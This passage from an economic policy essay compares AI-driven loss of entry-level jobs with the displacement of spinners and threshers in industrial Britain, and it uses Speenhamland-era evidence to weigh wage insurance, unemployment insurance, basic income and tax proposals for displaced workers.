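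Young people can lose access to exposed jobs without becoming unemployed, as when a graduate who fails to get a programming job goes to work in a shop. In the payroll records, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses, so total employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 per cent. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also uses the household survey and reports that young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell by about an eighth relative to other jobs and older workers. The number of young people in exposed jobs barely changed, so much of the relative loss consists of jobs that would have existed if exposed occupations had kept growing.

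National employment figures are too broad to show how displacement by AI compares with the loss of spinning and threshing work. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, reports that unemployment was nevertheless 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. Hourly pay had risen by 3.0 per cent over the year and prices by nearly 4 per cent. One economist Carbonaro quotes points out that an ageing workforce and lower immigration let the country keep unemployment low while adding fewer jobs.

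Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ far more than the measurements do. Humlum and Vestergaard cite two forecasts from 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, or about 0.7 per cent in total. Unemployment is far below Amodei's range, but his forecast runs until 2030. Acemoglu's forecast concerns productivity, so employment figures cannot test it directly.

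### Spinners, threshers and office workers

Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, argue that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only useful precedent for the wave of automation that technologists predict. They think no later episode displaced workers on the same scale. The Industrial Revolution's machines were also meant to replace human strength and dexterity, much as AI developers hope to replace human thinking, whereas earlier computers mainly helped people work. Enough time has also passed for historians to trace the revolution's effects to the end.

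So far the scale is very different, as the table shows.

| | Hand spinning | Threshing by hand | Jobs exposed to AI, to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lost work | Mostly women and children at home | Men on grain farms | People aged 22 to 25 looking for work |
| Size of the loss | An occupation of about 8 per cent of the British population | Up to half of a labourer's winter income | At most about 1 per cent of jobs in the American payroll sample |
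| Form of the loss | Lower pay, then no work | Longer unemployment in winter | Fewer openings |
| Other work | Scarce in many places into the 1830s | Scarce in winter | Less exposed jobs for the same age group grew by about 10 per cent |

The 1 per cent is a rough upper limit because the calculation counts the whole difference in growth between the two most exposed groups and the rest as an effect of AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in those two groups in 2022. The difference of 21 points therefore comes to about 12 per cent of the age group's jobs, or a little over 1 per cent of all jobs.

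Women are at greater risk in both cases. Their occupations are now more exposed to AI than men's at every age, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found larger average losses among young women than among young men.

AI has improved about as sharply as spinning machines did. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century, 2,000 after 1780 and 300 by about 1795. Yet most places in Eden's 1797 survey still had work for women, and threshing machines spread slowly until about 1810. Chatbots spread faster because they don't need a mill or horses. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, about 43 per cent of the Danish workplaces in Humlum and Vestergaard's survey encouraged the use of chatbots.

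### Whether new work was within reach

Acemoglu and Johnson are more optimistic about the spinners than Schneider is. They write that cheap machine-made yarn created a boom in handloom weaving, which employed many former spinners. They quote the Hammonds' view that an expanding trade soon absorbed anyone the spinning machines displaced.

On the available estimates, the cotton industry was too small to re-employ all the country's hand spinners. By Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, cotton employed about 240,000 handloom weavers and 126,000 factory workers in 1820. Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people spun by hand around 1770. Even if the cotton industry had hired only former spinners, it would have had room for about half of them. Most of its jobs were also in Lancashire. Weaving may well have given spinners work there, while a labourer's wife in Suffolk lost her spinning income and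 gained nothing from the boom.

In today's labour market the new work often goes to people who already have jobs. About 17 per cent of Danish chatbot users at workplaces with chatbot programmes said that the technology had given them entirely new tasks, such as checking what it produced. The earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 points faster than those of other workers. These gains do not help people whom no firm has hired.

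Schneider and Vipond describe an older case in which total employment changed little but existing workers lost out. When British bootmaking mechanised in the nineteenth century, about 150,000 jobs disappeared and 142,000 new ones appeared, but the old bootmakers did not move into them. With AI, newcomers are in danger of missing out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience protects older workers because AI more easily replaces knowledge that can be written down than knowledge gained on the job. If so, a 23-year-old who cannot get a first job also misses the experience that would later protect them.

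### Power and taxation

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that whether workers gain from machinery depends on their bargaining power as well as on the technology. Before 1832 fewer than one British man in ten could vote. Unions were illegal for the first quarter of the nineteenth century, and factory owners agreed not to hire workers who had left another mill nearby. Handloom weavers repeatedly petitioned Parliament with little success.

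Workers today can vote and join unions, which makes a repeat of that period less likely. But unions mainly protect people who already have jobs. Schneider and Vipond note that strong dockers' unions in some countries resisted layoffs for decades after shipping containers arrived. A graduate looking for work has no workplace to organise in. The threshers of 1830 knew which farmer had bought a machine, whereas an applicant who gets no reply cannot tell whether AI had anything to do with it. Acemoglu and Johnson add that employers can use AI to monitor staff more closely, which would weaken the position of those who are hired.

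The Old Poor Law could not tax most of the profits from the new machines, because a Lancashire mill paid nothing towards relief in a Suffolk village whose spinners it had put out of work. Parliament had taxed incomes nationally to pay for the war with France, but it dropped the tax in 1816. A modern government can collect money where profits are high and spend it where people have lost work.

A government will find it harder to fund income support if much of the profit from AI goes to companies abroad, which could happen in countries without large AI firms of their own. Automation also tends to reduce the share of national income that workers receive, so a government that depends heavily on taxes on wages could lose revenue while more people needed help.

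### Where the comparison fails

The Speenhamland scale was a response to expensive bread more than to machines. A scale tied to the price of a staple food would do little to make up the lost earnings of an office worker displaced by AI. The closer parallel is the winter relief that parishes paid after 1813, when bread was cheaper and jobs were scarcer.

Even that relief served to keep labourers nearby for the harvest, a purpose with no obvious equivalent today. A company that stops recruiting junior programmers has no similar reason to keep them nearby, so the hidden subsidy that Boyer describes would probably not arise.

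Parish finance also had faults that national systems avoid. For example, farmers who laid men off helped to set those men's relief. Technological change did not cause these faults, so they are weak evidence that supporting displaced workers must fail.

The analogy could also understate how disruptive AI will be. A spinning machine could not weave, so cheap yarn created weaving work for people. According to Schneider and Vipond, those who expect AI to cause permanent unemployment argue that it will also be able to do the new jobs it creates. They cite a poll in which 35 to 40 per cent of leading economists agreed that AI would increase long-term unemployment.

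### Temporary displacement or a lasting fall in demand

If AI only shifts work from some occupations to others, displaced people need an income while they look for another job, and perhaps help to train or move. If it lowers the demand for human labour generally, that support will run out before they find work, and they will need an income that does not depend on wages.

David Ricardo, the economist who wanted to abolish the poor laws, told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* withdrawing this view, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor". Acemoglu and Johnson think he was probably influenced by the troubles of the handloom weavers, whose average weekly pay fell from 20s. in 1806 to 8s. 3d. in 1820.

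The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame, cannot explain the whole fall in handloom weavers' pay. Britain had only 14,150 power looms in 1820, and piece rates for muslin at Bolton had been falling since about 1800, when almost all weaving was still done by hand. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start, so it attracted displaced spinners and many others. This crowding probably lowered pay before the machines did. Meanwhile the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000, so anyone counting only jobs would have thought the trade was thriving.

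The same could happen if young people who cannot get office jobs crowd into other occupations. Falling pay in those occupations, or job losses among experienced workers, would be an early sign of a wider fall in the demand for labour. Payroll data to June 2026 showed neither. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in basic pay between more and less exposed jobs, though their records leave out bonuses and shares. The evidence so far therefore fits a limited displacement of newcomers, but it does not establish whether the effect will stay limited, because the gap was still widening and AI systems are still improving.

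A change can also be temporary for a country but permanent for the people it affects. Acemoglu and Johnson find no mass unemployment in early industrial Britain, though the lack of statistics makes this hard to check for women who had worked at home. By their dating, real wages began to rise steadily in the middle or late 1830s, and new kinds of work spread widely after about 1850. A woman who was thirty when the Berkshire magistrates met in 1795 would have been about seventy when the rise in wages began.

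## Transfer designs for displaced workers, judged by the Speenhamland evidence

A government that wants to support people through fast technological change must decide how its payments will vary with their earnings. That choice determines how much of a pay cut a household bears and how much the government covers.

### Five designs and one pay cut

Suppose a household lives on a single wage of *w* dollars a week. A top-up pays whatever the household needs to reach a guaranteed floor *G*, as the bread scale did. A negative income tax pays *G* minus a share *t* of the wage. A flat basic income pays *G* whatever the household earns. A wage subsidy adds a share *s* to every dollar of pay. Wage insurance goes to people who have lost a job and found a worse-paid one. For a limited time, it pays a share *r* of the gap between the old wage, *w*₀, and the new one.

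In the table, each design pays $100 a week to a household earning $400, so the household starts with $500. The last column gives the household's income after the employer cuts the wage to $300.

| Design | Settings | Household income | Loss when the wage falls by $1 | Payment after the cut | Income after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-up | *G* = $500 | *G*, while *w* is below *G* | Nothing | $200 | $500 |
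| Negative income tax | *G* = $300, *t* = 0.5 | *w* + *G* − *tw* | 1 − *t*, or 50 cents | $150 | $450 |
| Flat basic income | *G* = $100 | *w* + *G* | $1 | $100 | $400 |
| Wage subsidy | *s* = 0.25 | *w* + *sw* | 1 + *s*, or $1.25 | $75 | $375 |
| Wage insurance | *w*₀ = $600, *r* = 0.5 | *w* + *r*(*w*₀ − *w*) | 1 − *r*, or 50 cents | $150 | $450 |

The employer saves $100 in each case. Under the top-up, the government replaces the full $100, so the household's income stays the same. Under the wage subsidy, the household loses $125 because the subsidy shrinks along with the wage, and the government saves $25.

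The same figures apply in reverse when pay rises. A household whose pay goes from $300 to $400 gains nothing under the top-up and $125 under the wage subsidy. As long as a payment depends on the current wage, a government can protect a household from pay cuts only by reducing what the household gains from pay rises.

### What happens if the worker says no

These formulas describe a pay cut that has happened. An employer can cut pay only if the worker accepts the lower wage, and that depends partly on what the worker would live on after refusing it.

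Suppose a household accepts a job only if it ends up at least $200 a week better off than if it refused, to make up for travel, childcare and lost time. Without support, the lowest wage it would accept is $200 a week. The table shows the lowest acceptable wage under each design, first if the household can keep its payment after refusing a job, then if refusal ends the payment.

| Design | Refusal has no penalty | Refusal ends the payment |
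|---|---|---|
| Top-up | $700 | Any wage |
| Negative income tax | $400 | Any wage |
| Flat basic income | $200 | $100 |
| Wage subsidy | $160 | $160 |
| Wage insurance | Any wage | Any wage |

The wage subsidy and wage insurance have the same figure in both columns because they go only to people in work. The top-up changes most. A household that has $500 without working gains only $200 from a job paying $700. If it would have nothing without working, it gains $500 from even the worst-paid job, because the top-up raises its income to $500.

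The Berkshire magistrates promised relief only to "industrious" men, so a labourer's situation there was closer to the right-hand column. He had little reason to resist a pay cut and risked losing his relief if he walked out.

In this example, a basic income of $100 does not change the lowest wage a worker would accept. In practice it could raise that wage, because people with some income can search longer for a job and people with more money often want more free time. A payment large enough to live on would strengthen both effects.

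Wages also depend on how many people are looking for work. A wage subsidy gives each worker the strongest reason to resist a pay cut, yet standard theory predicts that it lowers wages by drawing more people into the labour market. The formulas therefore show who bears a given pay cut, but not how far wages will fall or who ultimately gains.

### American wage insurance

The best evidence on transfers designed for displaced workers comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that ran from 1962 to 2022 for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. Most participants had to train for new work to receive extended unemployment benefits. From 2009, those aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance without having to train. It paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for two years, to a maximum of $10,000, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year.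 A worker whose wages fell from $50,000 to $40,000 could receive $5,000 a year.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. They compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with those who lost them just before. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which could draw some people out of work. To allow for this, they made the same comparison at firms whose applications to the programme the government had refused, and subtracted any difference they found.

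Eligibility for wage insurance raised the share of people in work by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect faded to nothing after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more in wages than people just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. They earned more mainly because they returned to work about three months sooner. Hyman and colleagues calculate that the programme more than paid for itself through extra tax and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

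The study found no sign that wage insurance led to lower pay or worse employers, as critics had feared. It also found that the insurance did not help people move into growing industries, which supporters had hoped it would. Hyman and colleagues suggest that eligible people searched harder and accepted lower offers, but that long unemployment would have reduced their offers anyway. The estimates are good evidence for workers around 50. They are large for a scheme whose average recipient collected about $5,600, and the adjustment for disability benefits makes them larger than the simple age comparison does.

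Employers could hardly have used this scheme to cut wages, because fewer than 0.3 per cent of people making new claims for unemployment benefits were eligible, employers did not know which applicants qualified, and the government paid the workers directly. Under Speenhamland, by contrast, a Berkshire farmer knew which of his men the parish would support. Hyman, Kovak and Leive, summarising their results in *Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), warn that employers might offer lower wages if a larger scheme covered many of their applicants.

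Under a larger scheme, people who return to work sooner may take jobs that others would have had when jobs are scarce. The study could not measure this effect, which would matter most if AI reduced the total demand for labour. Wage insurance is also temporary. In the example above, the household on $300 would have $450 a week for two years and then lose a third of its income if its pay had not recovered.

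Foreign experience shows how easily eligibility rules can keep people out. A Canadian trial in five cities covered 75 per cent of lost pay but required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and few received payments. A German scheme required workers to apply before starting the new job, and few joined. Both schemes had weak results. Another Canadian scheme paid half the gap between a person's earnings and a fixed benchmark. It raised employment about as much as the American programme and paid for itself, although people had only a year to find full-time work.

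Some countries instead require employers to give severance pay. Parsons (2023), in *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?*, treats it as a common way to insure against lower pay in the next job. Because the amount is fixed when the job ends, it does not rise if the next job pays less. The worker bears all of any pay cut and keeps all of any rise, but someone who quickly finds an equally good job receives as much severance as someone who never does.

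Wage insurance has a more basic limit for AI displacement. The clearest sign so far is that firms are hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25 into jobs exposed to AI. A graduate who has never had such a job has no old wage, so *w*₀ is zero and wage insurance pays nothing.

### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance has the same gap, since it supports people who have lost a job through no fault of their own. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* describes America's joint federal-state system as a temporary, partial replacement of wages. In most states it lasts up to 26 weeks.

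How much support people get depends heavily on where they live. Fewer than 13 per cent of unemployed people in Kentucky, Florida, North Carolina and Virginia received benefits in 2023, according to *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*, published by the workers' rights group NELP. The average payment was below $300 a week in ten states and below $221 in Mississippi.

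Unemployment insurance also affects pay differently from wage insurance because it stops when a person takes a job. If someone receives $300 a week, a new job must pay $500 to leave them $200 better off. The benefit gives them time to turn down a bad offer, but it may also keep them out of work longer. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, concludes from existing research that generous support generally does little to discourage work. She adds that any such effect matters less if jobs become scarce across the economy, because people then cannot shorten their unemployment much by searching harder.

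### Proposals in 2026

Many current proposals fit Marinescu's distinction between a short rise in unemployment and a lasting shortage of jobs. For a short rise, most reformers want better unemployment insurance. The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senate Democrats led by Ron Wyden introduced on 23 October 2026, would set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of workers and extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). It joined several other bills on AI and jobs, many of which focus on training (CBS News, 2026, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*).

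In *AI Disruption Plan*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Horwitz and Moller (2026) also propose a national minimum benefit. They would add apprenticeships and offer wage insurance to older people whom AI pushes into worse-paid work. The economist Robert Litan, who first proposed wage insurance in the 1980s, has published a plan for "transition insurance" with cost estimates (*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, 2026).

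The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for repairing the general system instead of creating special schemes for AI. The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance supports this view. Its investigators had to decide whether imports or something else, such as automation, had caused each layoff, and they approved about 61 per cent of applications. Showing that AI caused a layoff would often be harder, and showing that it caused a firm not to hire someone would be harder still.

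Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes different measures for different levels of unemployment. At 10 per cent, the main response is expanded unemployment insurance, with extra help for particular industries and for basic needs. At unprecedented levels, the company would consider basic income and sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds that a government owns for the public. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed $200 million to a fund for research trials and evaluations of policies it considers promising.

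OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, proposes cash, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically once disruption passed a set threshold. It also proposes a public wealth fund and benefits that workers keep when they change employer. AI companies have an interest in this debate, since generous public support could make people more willing to accept their products. That interest is a reason to examine who would pay for the proposals, but not a reason to reject them.

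The head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear. *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz now thinks basic income deserves serious consideration, and that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested it could cushion the disruption. Neither has committed the government to a scheme. The Marshall Islands, a small Pacific country, already pays its citizens an unconditional national transfer, according to El Ciudadano's *Universal Basic Income Transitions from Concept to Reality* (2026).

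Others want governments to pay for jobs instead of incomes. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an American bill that would tax tokens, the units of text that AI models process. If AI caused mass unemployment, the money would pay for work in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

Solon and Gramm, writing for the conservative Hudson Institute, oppose this whole approach. They argue that earlier programmes did little for people moving between jobs, raised costs for everyone else and could leave millions idle. Wage insurance is a counterexample, since eligible people worked more and the government saved money. But that was a small programme for older workers, so its results may not hold for other forms of support.

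### Where the money would come from

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, estimate that about three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour, and warn that AI could shrink it. (Anton Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no part in the analysis.)

They recommend moving towards taxes on consumption. A tax on the AI services that people buy would raise money without making investment more expensive for firms. For the same reason, they oppose taxes on robots or computing power for now, and they would exempt firms that use AI to make other things from any token tax. They would also tax economic rents, meaning profits above what a firm needs to make an investment worthwhile, which a monopoly in AI could earn. If AI systems eventually ran companies and reinvested nearly everything they earned, governments might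 have to tax the growth of their assets directly.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes*, are more enthusiastic about token taxes, which they would charge whenever a customer buys the use of a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, has suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax (Knight 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). Horwitz and Moller would tax investment income more like wages, with a separate allowance of $31,500 for a married couple, which they estimate would raise about $40 billion a year. They would also end a rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited, which could raise more than $200 billion over a decade.

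Together these two changes would raise about $60 billion a year, enough to pay $1,000 a month to 5 million people. That could fund a large programme for displaced workers. Paying the same sum to every American adult would cost more than $3 trillion a year before any of it came back in tax.

A public wealth fund avoids new taxes on wages, but it takes time to build. If a fund paid out 4 per cent of its value a year, it would need $300,000 of assets to pay one person $1,000 a month. Korinek and Lockwood like such funds because their returns would grow with AI's effect on the economy. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British Labour MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund, which would help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth from it. A fund started after people had lost their jobs would help them too late, unless the government gave it large shareholdings at the start.

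How a basic income is funded also affects how much of a pay cut a household bears. Suppose a government pays everyone $300 a week and funds it by taking 50 per cent of all earnings. A household earning $400 then has $500, and if its wage falls to $300 it has $450. Both amounts are the same as under the negative income tax. The household bears the full pay cut only if the money comes from another source, such as profits or consumption.

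A consumption tax that raises prices reduces what recipients can buy with their payments. If a 10 per cent tax raised prices by 10 per cent, $500 would buy what about $455 bought before. Korinek and Lockwood accept that inequality could grow, and want the whole system of taxes and benefits to offset it. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers several scenarios for growth, inequality and job losses.

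### For and against a basic income

Advocates of a basic income base their case on ownership as well as unemployment. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, argues that if firms can produce more with fewer workers, the public should share in the gains even if most people keep their jobs. Mureithi also cites the writer Martin Ford, who thinks consumers will need another source of spending money if wages no longer provide it.

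A flat payment would also reach graduates whom no firm has hired, and nobody would have to decide whether AI was to blame for someone's lack of work. It avoids the bread scale's worst fault because it does not shrink as earnings rise.

Critics reply that a universal payment gives most of its money to people who have lost nothing. A basic income of $100 a week would also pay the same amount to the unemployed graduate and to a programmer whose weekly earnings fell from $1,500 to $600. Wage insurance that covered half the gap, without a cap, would pay the programmer $450 and the graduate nothing. Basic income is therefore poorly suited to replacing lost incomes, but wage insurance would be useless for many of the people a government worries about if it wants to protect everyone from poverty.

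The critics' worry about work has some support, since recipients in the largest recent American trial worked one to two fewer hours a week. This modest fall would matter much less in the world Amodei and Ford describe than in a country that still needed all the labour it could get. According to Knight, Sam Altman of OpenAI, who helped to start that trial, no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone would be enough. He prefers giving people a stake in AI's output, through a public fund or a share of computing power.

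Speenhamland cannot settle the debate over universal payments, because no parish paid everyone regardless of need. The fixed child allowance came closest, since it did not fall when the father earned more. Evidence that more young children died after parishes cut such allowances supports advocates' claim that regular cash protects poor families. Boyer's disputed finding that allowances raised births supports critics' claim that payments change behaviour in ways their designers may not intend.

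### General lessons that people have drawn

Critics and defenders of income support have also drawn broader lessons from the Old Poor Law. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Lesson | Does the evidence support it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Employers gain from support for people in work | Partly | Farmers probably replaced much of the relief that parishes cut after 1834 with pay, but the estimate is imprecise |
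| A full top-up weakens the reason to work | Yes | This follows from the arithmetic of the scale, and named employers described it |
| Support ruins a workforce | No | Wheat output grew much faster than the number of farm workers |
| Spending on support grows without limit | No | It peaked in 1818, and in the south-east it had fallen whenever bread became cheaper |
| Support keeps people where there is no work | Mostly not | Cutting relief after 1834 barely changed parish populations |
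| Support makes people accept new machines | Mostly not | The Swing riots were most common in counties with high relief |
| Families can easily manage when support ends | No | Thefts and young children's deaths rose after the cuts |
| A universal basic income would fail in the same way | No evidence | Parishes never tried one |

Counties with more relief had fewer food riots before 1815, which qualifies the conclusion about machines. But cash alone may not make people accept losing an occupation.

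### Rising prices and quick payment

Whichever formula a government chooses, the evidence supports some link between payments and living costs, as in the bread scale. Prices in the United States rose by nearly 4 per cent over the year to November 2026. At 4 per cent a year, a fixed floor of $500 would after five years buy only what about $411 buys today.

A written index does not protect people if officials can rewrite it. The Cambridge magistrates of 1821 promised a couple with three children far less bread than the Berkshire scale had. Linking payments to prices keeps their buying power constant while everyone else may be getting richer from AI, and linking them to wages would cut them if wages fell. The Old Poor Law offers no evidence on which index is better, because labourers' problem in 1795 was the cost of food, not exclusion from a boom.

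Parishes could respond quickly because overseers paid people every week and could see who was out of work. In the south-eastern parishes Baugh studied, relief spending closely followed the price of wheat, which supports fast and flexible relief in a temporary crisis.

National triggers try to achieve the same speed by extending benefits automatically, but they may miss job losses concentrated in one group or place. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, less than half the level at which Wyden's bill would extend benefits to 52 weeks. The jobs that young people may have lost to AI come to at most about 1 per cent of all jobs, so even if every loss had left someone unemployed, the rate would be far below the trigger. In 1831 a national average would have hidden the gap in relief spending between Sussex and Lancashire. A trigger for a region, an age group or an occupation would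 catch such cases sooner, though with more room for argument about where to draw the line.

### Who pays and who decides

The evidence against letting small areas fund their own support is strong. Local funding gave farmers a reason to turn away men with savings, such as John Walford. It also gave parishes a reason to remove newcomers, and the parishes with the most unemployment had the smallest tax base to fund support. American states are much larger than parishes, but the gap between Mississippi's benefits and those elsewhere shows that state funding and rules can still leave displaced workers with very different support.

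National funding also has a drawback, because employers pay almost none of the cost when they lay people off. Many American states reduce this problem by charging employers more unemployment tax when their former workers claim more benefits. A similar charge would discourage layoffs, but it might also make firms more cautious about hiring, where AI's effects have appeared first.

Employers should not decide who qualifies for support. The history clearly supports this, since the farmers who dominated most rural vestries could gain from laying men off. The evidence on local officials is more mixed. They knew their neighbours well enough to stop many people from refusing work, but they could also turn away people in need.

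*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez 2026) proposes that trade unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, so that unemployed people would come into contact with unions. Unlike the farmers on parish vestries, unions would not gain from low wages. But they might favour their own members, and graduates who have never had a job have no union. No English parish tried anything similar, so the Old Poor Law cannot show how well this would work.

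### Moving, working and a minimum wage

Displaced workers should keep their support when they move. The evidence moderately favours this, because parishes such as Kirkby Lonsdale sent money to people who had left for industrial towns. But relief available only in the village seems to have kept few people from leaving. American wage insurance did not tie workers to a place, and those eligible were still no more likely to move. The main reason to make support portable is therefore to protect people who would move anyway.

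Work requirements are harder to judge. Parish officers could stop a man's relief if he refused a job, which probably limited idleness. But the work parishes invented to occupy people had a poor reputation, probably in part because it offered no prospects. Proposals to pay displaced workers to build houses or care for old people would avoid this problem only if the jobs were useful and offered prospects. The requirements also gave employers more power, since a man who risked losing his relief could not easily turn down a low wage. The evidence supports keeping work requirements mild where the payment tops up earnings, but it doesn't cover unconditional payments.

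There is also no direct evidence on combining allowances with a legal minimum wage, because Parliament rejected Whitbread's bills. The case for combining them rests on the formulas and on modern labour markets. It is strongest for top-ups with work conditions and for large-scale wage insurance, under which some workers might accept almost any wage. If the minimum in the earlier example were $350 a week, the employer could cut the $400 wage by only $50, and the public would pay half as much towards the cut under the top-up. The employer might cut hours instead, so officials would need to check weekly earnings as well as the hourly rate.
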